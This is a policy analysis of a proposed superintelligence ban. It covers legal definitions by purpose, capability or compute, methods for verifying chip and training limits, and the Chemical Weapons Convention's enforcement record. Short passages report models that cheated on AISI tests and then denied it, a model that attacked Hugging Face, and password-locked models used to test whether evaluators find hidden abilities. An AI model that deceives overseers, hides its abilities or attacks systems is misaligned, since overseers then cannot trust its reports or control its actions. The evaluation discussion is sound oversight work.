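The treaties on biological and chemical weapons ban materials according to their intended purpose instead of a fixed list, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating drinking water but not for filling artillery shells.

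This rule remains useful over time because it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The chemical treaty's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, but the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, already breached the treaty.

Defining a ban by purpose works for chemicals partly because type and quantity are evidence of purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but not a tonne. A general-purpose AI model offers no comparable evidence. The same parameters can help to design a vaccine or a virus, and a single copy can serve millions of users. A company with peaceful intentions would also build a very large model, and could honestly say that it was never meant for weapons.

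A purpose test would also miss accidents. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July and did not intend to attack anyone. The test could catch useful work too, such as a security company training a model to break into systems in order to repair them. The law could allow defensive purposes, as the biological treaty does, but attackers could then claim that their work was defensive.

A definition based on purpose works better for specialised models. If a laboratory trained a model mainly on the genomes of dangerous viruses and data about how they spread, the choice of data would be evidence of the model's purpose. Such a definition could also help against companies that openly pursue superintelligence, such as Meta, which named its main AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. But a company could easily rename its project, and ControlAI's draft law deals with this by covering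 reckless as well as deliberate development. Recklessness depends on what a developer should have foreseen, so a court would again have to judge what the model was likely to be able to do.

### Does the Sanders-Casar definition already cover Astra?

The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of the forbidden system appears to have narrowed. The summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The text introduced on 23 September covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Stan adds that the system must do so in most domains or tasks.

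OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day the senator announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could quote that remark in court.

On an ordinary reading, the summary's definition already covers Astra. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Astra is also strong at mathematics, and language models have long been able to translate, summarise and answer examination questions about as well as most people. Together these tasks make up "a broad range", which need not include every task or even most of them. Reason's complaint that the bill would outlaw today's AI is therefore a fair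 criticism of the summary, whose definition would probably cover several older models too.

The introduced text is less clear, because a court would need a list of domains and a human to compare with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers one possible list of ten cognitive domains and uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It gave GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, a little under 60%, including zero for storing new long-term memories. Astra would presumably do better, but "most domains" could mean six of these ten or most of the tasks in the economy, which might give different answers. The choice of human matters as much as the list, since Astra may be better at law than an average adult but worse than an experienced judge.

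*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues that no such list will work well, because AI combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. If so, there may never be a moment when AI passes "human level". A model could be extremely dangerous while failing simple tasks, and the definition would not cover it.

The bill's second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to what the sponsors fear, and nothing suggests that it covers Astra. But nobody can test for that ability directly, so in practice applying the definition would depend on forecasts from smaller tests.

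Other parts of the bill would probably cover Astra anyway. OpenAI does not publish how much computing power it used, but the total is almost certainly above the 10^25 operations at which the pause begins. Roll Call also reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with the precursor characteristics, which include the capacity to deceive humans. Taken literally, that ban would forbid the models that cheated in AISI's tests and then denied it. Stan, however, describes one of the characteristics, a system's ability to change its own functions, only as a warning sign. The difference matters to developers because the pause is temporary and the ban is permanent.

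### Leaving out a dangerous ability

A definition based on capability would be easier to accept if developers could remove the forbidden ability and keep the rest of the model. The Sanders-Casar bill assumes that they often can, since the new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", including the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks.

Suppose a developer filtered material about cyberattacks out of a new model's training data. The model scores 81% on a hacking test. It would have scored 90.5% without the filter, and the developer's previous model scored 33%.

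The filter would double the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score would still have risen by 48 points instead of 57.5, so the filter would have removed only about a sixth of the improvement. This result is plausible because hacking relies on skills that any good programming model needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding its errors. A developer could remove those skills too, but the model would then be much less useful for writing or repairing software.

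If the developer then published the model's parameters, anyone could train it further on the missing material, which would usually cost far less than training a new model. A capability ban that accepted this kind of removal would have to account for how much ability an outsider could restore, as well as the model's score at release.

Filtering may work better in biology, where dangerous work depends more on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a larger model that can search the internet might find it on its own. These results give some support to a capability ban on help with biological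 weapons, and much less to one on help with cyberattacks.

### What would settle it

Sponsors could test their definitions before a vote by giving several panels of lawyers and engineers the text of a bill and the same technical files on twenty existing models. The panels would work separately. If they sorted the models in nearly the same way, a developer could probably predict how a court would rule. If they disagreed about Astra, the definition would need a list of tasks, a human standard and a passing score.

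Regulators could better judge a compute threshold if they knew how closely dangerous abilities track the number of training operations among models trained in the same year. If the relationship is close, a regulator able to revise the threshold every few months could keep it near the level at which models become dangerous. If some models need only a tenth as many operations as others to reach the same ability, the threshold would have to be low enough to catch the most efficient ones, and it would stop a great deal of harmless training.

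Capability tests need to be tried on models whose abilities are already known. Researchers can train a model to reveal an ability only when it receives a password, then ask independent testers to find out what the model can do without giving them the password. Regulators could also compare a developer's test results with what outsiders got the same model to do over the following year. If testers regularly missed abilities that outsiders found, regulators could not treat a passing result as permission to continue development.

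These trials could show that a combined rule works, in which projects above a compute threshold need approval and must pass capability tests to continue. Such a rule would be precise enough for conditional limits on help with weapons or on cyberattacks. Superintelligence is harder to define because there is no example to test a definition against. A ban on it would have to forbid something measurable well short of the danger, as the draft treaty does by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits is trying to build superintelligence. Drink-driving laws similarly set a blood alcohol limit that applies whether or not a particular driver was dangerous. Legislators can base that limit on many years of accident records, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

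## Can compliance be verified?

Governments that agree on a training limit would have to verify each other's compliance, mostly by monitoring chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Models and training code are harder to monitor because they take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses for power consumption alone to be good evidence of training.

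### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors need to know where chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a government that wants to cheat will target the weakest of these checks. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing a forbidden training run at a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. The government would build a secret one, and better monitoring of declared sites would not stop it.

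Undeclared chips are probably the weakest point in verification. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found that the eight proposals they examined concentrate on sites inspectors already know about. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in training methods and training runs spread over many small sites, so the task may turn out easier than they expect. But the five years start only when that effort begins, and in early 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the necessary research was getting little or no attention.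 The main grants they list total between $6 million and $14 million.

These are mainly judgements about technology. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that leaders strongly support an agreement. A method that works technically could still be useless if the US government refused to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

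### How many chips matter

An H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in a number format often used for training. Chips lose time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A training run of *C* operations on *N* chips therefore takes

*C* ÷ (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

| H100 chips | Power needed | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
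|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years, rather than five, to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in their draft treaty. Their estimate is shorter because they assume a faster, less precise number format and more efficient use of the chips.

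The same formula gives the smallest cluster worth registering. If governments want a year to notice and stop an illegal run, they need to register every group of more than about 80 chips under a limit of 10^24, but only groups of more than about 8,000 under a limit of 10^26. The draft's threshold of 16 chips therefore leaves a safety margin. If better training methods keep cutting the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, that margin will be gone in about 18 months, because 16 chips will then be able to do in a year what now takes them five.

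**Breakout time.** A government that decided to break the treaty openly would still have its registered chips. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could exceed the draft's limit the same day and finish a run of 10^26 operations within a month, though building a superintelligence might take much longer. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in use shortens breakout time. If countries scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI in the meantime.

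**Comparison with nuclear material.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For material ready to use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within a month. By the same one-month standard, a significant quantity of chips would be about 1,000 H100s under the draft's limit and about 100,000 under a limit of 10^26.

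The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes from year to year, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability might fall by two-thirds in a year. Diverting plutonium also requires removing it from its proper place and turning it into a weapon. A developer can misuse declared chips without moving them, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips are used for as well as count them.

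### Registering chips and following new ones

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. China has begun to produce notable AI chips of its own, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

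Under the draft treaty, countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction. A register shows who owns the chips and where they are, which could help an enemy choose targets. But this information is far less sensitive than the models themselves, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

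Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably doing ordinary commercial work. But a million chips could form a thousand clusters of 1,000, each able to exceed the draft's limit in a month, and inspectors would have to rule out the existence of such clusters.

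### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can look for large data centres without anyone's permission, but their images show little beyond a site's position and size. The best clue to a data centre is its cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

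In a test, a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed the four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence of where the detection limit lies, and intelligence agencies may be able to do much better. But the sites in the test may not have been hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively concealing its chips could keep a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

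Electricity companies' records can narrow the search, since data centres draw a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners. By one 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 known data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. The records would therefore give inspectors a list of places to visit but would not prove a violation. Inspectors would also need the country's cooperation to use the records, which could show foreigners how busy its factories were.

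How well governments can police a ban from outside depends heavily on the computing limit they choose. A violator would need 100,000 H100s to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month, and that many chips are hard to hide. A run of 10^24 would need 1,000, which satellites will probably miss. As better training methods force governments to lower the limit, violations will become harder to detect.

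### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can check serial numbers against the register, look for missing chips and confirm that equipment is switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as possible now. There are good precedents in nuclear regulation. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

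Inspectors cannot tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. Visits also take a lot of labour and leave the hardware unchecked between them. The strictest kind of audit would add continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware, but its proponents call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Foreign inspectors might learn how a data centre is laid out and protected, or what a military customer uses it for. The draft treaty bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and allows more automatic monitoring and fewer visits at sensitive sites. This protects secrets, but it gives other countries less access to the sites they are most likely to suspect.

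The draft treaty requires chips to be switched off when doubt remains. This is reliable and exposes few secrets, but the owner loses the use of the chips. Most of the methods that follow are meant to let owners keep their chips running while showing that they do only permitted work.

### Checks built into chips, and devices beside them

Some AI chips already have security features that could help verify compliance. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could be designed to keep a signed record of each training run. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test on private data and see only the result. In principle, an inspector could confirm that a model passed a safety test, or that its training stayed below the limit, without seeing the model.

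This method could reveal more about what chips do than any other, while exposing the fewest secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests of this kind with Anthropic. But the features were not designed to withstand a government that controls the building and has months to attack the hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own technologies of this type and those of its rival AMD.

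Designing better features and getting them into most of the world's chips would take years. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust checks built into American chips, or the United States would have to trust checks built into Chinese chips. Some designs would also enforce the rules by blocking unapproved work, but whoever controlled the approvals could shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses that power.

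Devices separate from the chips avoid some of these problems. Network taps record data passing between chips, and sensors measure the chips' power use or heat. Both sides could examine the design, and engineers could add the devices to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce them in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. They expect both on-chip and off-chip checks to be "circumventable until there is substantial progress".

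Research from 2026 is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a schematic design for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is not meant to find undeclared chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings included training hidden within declared use, which is the right kind of test. But the current in one chip is much easier to interpret than that in a data centre with thousands of chips doing different jobs.

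Precision matters because data centres are so large. If sensors can account for 99% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the missing 1% is the work of 1,000 chips. That many chips is far too few for a run of 10^26 operations in a month, but enough for one of 10^24.

Inspectors could also limit what chips can do. Training a large model currently requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does, so connecting them with slower cables would let people run existing models but make large training runs impractical. This is simpler than interpreting sensor readings, though it will become less effective if developers learn to train well over slow connections.

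### Re-running samples of declared training

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of a training run without repeating all of it. Researchers have since refined the method, but the basic steps are the same:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and keeps a record of the data and code used between them.
2. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random.
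3. For each one, they load the earlier copy onto chips they trust and repeat the training with the declared data and code.
4. They compare the result with the later copy. A close match is evidence that the developer really did the training it declared.

If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of picking at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

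Inspectors who check 50 randomly chosen intervals of a record have a 92% chance of finding at least one false interval if 5% of the record is false, but only about a 40% chance if 1% is false. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false interval they check. Researchers do not yet know how to detect every record designed to pass the test.

Re-running the declared work also wouldn't reveal any training that the developer left out of the record. Inspectors would still need sensors or network taps to show that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running.

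A developer would have to provide its model, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build and guard a neutral data centre together, where agreed programs could examine this material and report only whether it complied. The developer would first supply a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that locks in the contents of a file without revealing them, so it could not substitute a different model later. In 2025 Harack and colleagues listed a practical plan for such a centre as research still to be done.

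### Interviews and whistleblowers

Many people help build a frontier model, and any of them might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Governments could quickly set up protected reporting channels and regular interviews, since neither needs new technology. Baker and colleagues therefore consider these methods the most ready for use. They are also among the few methods that could uncover hidden sites or forbidden research as well as misuse of declared chips.

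Nobody knows how reliable evidence from staff would be. A government could use a small, loyal team for banned work, and staff might lie convincingly in interviews. There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI does more of the work, although people would probably still build the data centres and run the organisation. Employees could reveal far more than inspectors need to know, so Baker and colleagues suggest restricting interviews to agreed questions.

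Whistleblowers are most useful when combined with technical checks. Someone trying to defeat a monitored chip's security would need help from engineers, any of whom could report the attempt.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI companies began small trials of something like resident inspection in autumn 2026. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

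Earlier assessments gave outsiders less independence. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. The new arrangements also build on a pilot in February and March, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

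These arrangements show that competing companies will let the same outsiders examine unreleased models. That is encouraging, because a treaty that covered only products on sale would miss models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Publishing the reviews can also make the process easier to check. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, it published both its original and its updated review and explained the differences.

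However, the companies chose to admit these evaluators and helped decide what they could see. The evaluators' job is to study models and safeguards, not to count chips or search for secret data centres. Redaction would also be a much bigger problem between governments. Readers who trust METR may accept its October conclusions despite Anthropic's redactions, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American evaluator's word that an American company had stopped.

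### What inspectors could not control

**Further training and use of existing models.** The draft treaty limits further training to 10^23 operations. A thousand H100 chips could exceed that in three days, and 16 could do so in about six months. Running a model takes even less computing power and is harder to police. Power and network readings might show that a model is running, but inspectors would have to see its tasks to know whether it was being used, for example, to design its successor. Seeing those tasks would expose customers' private and commercial information.

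A better training method can begin as an idea in one person's head. Inspectors could question researchers and compare the methods used in declared runs with the draft's list of approved training methods. An unlisted method would be evidence of forbidden research, but this check would catch an idea only once a developer used it openly.

**Open-weight models.** Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no government can recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. OpenAI designed its open-weight gpt-oss-120B to run on a single chip with as much memory as an H100, so a chip register with a 16-chip threshold would not cover everyone able to use it. A ban can stop developers from publishing more capable models, and inspectors can look for large-scale further training of models already released. But if one of those models turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to protect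 likely targets or restrict far smaller numbers of chips.

Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to prevent violations forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. They see it as a way to keep the newest capabilities under supervision while people prepare defences against them. This is a good argument for verifying a temporary ban or conditional limits, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

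### How to test verification

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) calls for exercises in which one team tries to evade inspection and another tries to catch it. Baker and colleagues want pilot projects, followed by attacks by the world's best security experts, before the equipment is mass-produced.

A convincing test of verification could take place in a data centre that American and Chinese teams equip together. The operators would follow the rules in some trials and secretly attempt a training run above the limit in others, and the inspectors would not know which was which. The inspectors would have to catch 29 out of 29 attempted violations to show, with 95% confidence, that they can catch at least nine in ten. They would also need very few false alarms. If they checked 1,000 sites each week and wrongly accused 1% of those that complied,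 they would make about ten false accusations a week, and governments would soon stop taking their accusations seriously. A separate team could pose as dishonest inspectors and try to steal a dummy model, to test how well the system protects secrets.

A second exercise would test how well governments can find hidden data centres. Each government could choose sites on its own territory that the other did not know about, with about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chips, and give the other a fixed time to find them. Suppose the searchers found all the sites with 10,000 chips but few of the smaller ones. A site too small for them to find would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 operations, which would give governments time to discover it by other means, but it might exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a few days.

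## The chemical weapons ban and its enforcement

Exercises can test whether inspectors would catch a violator, but not how governments would then respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides real cases of that response. It bans its members from developing chemical weapons as well as owning or using them, and inspectors have checked both armies and private factories under it since 1997.

### The Geneva Protocol

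Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and in 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Protocol left countries free to acquire and stockpile the weapons (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). Many members also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised only not to use gas first. The Protocol had no inspectors or penalties.

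In 1928 Italy joined the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but from late 1935 it dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, but these left out oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936 after Italy had won.

Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war, for half a century when it began using mustard gas, and later nerve agents, against Iran in the 1980s. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984, and the Security Council condemned Iraq in 1986 but imposed no sanctions. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands.

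In both wars the attacker already had chemical weapons and expected little punishment for using them. The negotiators of the next treaty focused mainly on keeping states from having the weapons, so they banned possession. Zanders credits the Protocol with making this ban possible, because it had already discredited chemical warfare.

### What the Convention requires

Members of the Convention promise never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The general-purpose criterion extends the ban to any toxic chemical intended for a weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance.

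Inspectors cannot examine every chemical, so the treaty lists the most important ones in three schedules.

| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as making inks | Plants declare amounts above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspectors give 48 hours' notice |
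| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | Many, such as making plastics and pesticides | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year; inspectors give five days' notice |

Members declare their plants every year. Inspectors visit some of them to check the equipment and records against the declaration and to look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They also visit factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these factories could switch to making weapons.

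The ban on development is much harder to check than the ban on stockpiles. A laboratory can invent a new nerve agent with a few grams of material, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine do not have to declare them. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the later stages, when a country needs tonnes of material and a factory.

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a **challenge inspection** of any site in that country, declared or not, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Inspectors can arrive at the border with 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, allows an inspection only if its own council approves it.

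To protect its secrets, the accused country may still cover documents, turn off computers and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms. It can also keep them out of the suspect site for up to 108 hours after they reach the border, which may be long enough to move a small stock of weapons.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation and may reveal what the accuser's spies know. If the search finds nothing, the accuser looks foolish. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

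Members have preferred milder steps. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the treaty to ask Sudan about reports of chemical attacks, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The OPCW could only watch the exchange because it has no authority to open a case itself.

The Convention also puts pressure on countries that stay out. Members may not sell them any Schedule 1 chemicals or, since 2000, any Schedule 2 chemicals, and must get a guarantee of peaceful use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals.

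Each member must also pass criminal laws that apply the ban to people and companies. These laws matter most against private groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By November 2025, the OPCW counted 131 members with comprehensive laws. The other 62 had only partial laws or none.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspection

Chemical companies had little to lose from the ban itself because they earned almost nothing from weapons. In the 1980s, the news that Western firms had supplied Iraq's weapons programme embarrassed the whole industry, so a treaty that cleared honest companies of suspicion was worth some inconvenience to them.

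Chemical companies also stood to lose sales if their own governments stayed out of the treaty. The main American trade association estimated that the treaty's trade limits could cost US companies up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

Companies also helped design the inspections. Several hosted trial visits while diplomats were still negotiating, which showed both sides how much inspectors needed to see. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the resulting compromise, in which members disclose enough to demonstrate compliance and the organisation protects the sensitive information it receives.

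AI companies have much more to lose from a ban than chemical companies did. A chemical company could give up nerve gas and keep nearly all its sales, but a ban on more capable models would forbid the product that AI companies are competing to build. They might more readily accept conditional limits with inspections, particularly if the same inspectors also visited their rivals. The trade pressure used to enforce the chemical weapons ban would also work well for AI, since the draft AI treaty would normally stop members from selling AI chips to countries outside it.

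### Destroying the declared weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023.

Destroying the weapons took much longer than planned. The original deadline was 2007, and the treaty allowed extensions only until 2012. FAS, an American research group, reported that members had destroyed just over a third of the declared total eleven years after the treaty took effect. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The delays had mostly practical causes, such as cost and local opposition to incinerators. When both countries missed the 2012 deadline, the other members let them continue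 and asked for more frequent reports.

Japan abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China during the Second World War, and some are still in the ground. By October 2025 teams had recovered 170,762 items, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659 of them.

### Syria

Syria shows how much a member can hide even when inspectors suspect it of lying. In August 2013, before Syria had joined the ban, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The next month, under pressure from Russia and the United States, President Bashar al-Assad agreed to join to avoid American air strikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*).

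The agreement worked well at first. Syria handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an American ship, the Cape Ray, destroyed most of them at sea, according to Business Recorder. Inspectors later verified that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared had been destroyed.

But the attacks continued. From 2014 government helicopters dropped chlorine, which is not on any schedule because it has many ordinary uses. In April 2017 the government used sarin, which it had supposedly given up, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. A year later it used chlorine in Douma. Flatoff (2026) notes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the United States responded to both attacks with air strikes.

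In 2015 the Security Council created a team of UN and OPCW investigators to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several of them. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria, and that autumn Russia vetoed the extension of the team's mandate, which ended its work.

The OPCW's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to create an Investigation and Identification Team within the OPCW, where no country has a veto. The team blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks, but Syria did not let it into the country until after Assad fell.

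In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, reveal the facilities behind three attacks in 2017 and explain the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done so to any country, but this was a mild penalty for a government that had survived sanctions and years of civil war.

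After Assad lost power in Syria in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) estimates that more than 100 others may have been involved. Inspectors had identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved.

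In May 2026 they found the proof they had lacked, a cache containing more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it, according to Abdulghany in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The stock was small compared with the 1,300 tonnes Syria had given up, but it was enough for several more attacks.

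Inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration, but Assad kept chemical weapons for as long as he was in power. The OPCW's head was therefore only half right to say in 2025 that Assad's government had tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead inspectors.

Nobody can be sure of finding everything, even when the government cooperates. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could examine them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he does not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes on the old sites have complicated the search.

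In July 2026 the executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). In late May Syria had still completed none of the measures demanded in 2020, so the council seems to have been rewarding the new government's cooperation. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs, the first destruction of declared weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria destroyed the first of the old government's chemical missiles in November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

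### The Novichok poisonings

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers put Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died in July 2018 after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison.

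Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical, and its laboratories confirmed the British result but did not say who had made the chemical. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

Members agreed in 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone in Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not itself listed. It was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but inspectors had little chance of finding such a weapon in advance because an assassin needs only a tiny amount.

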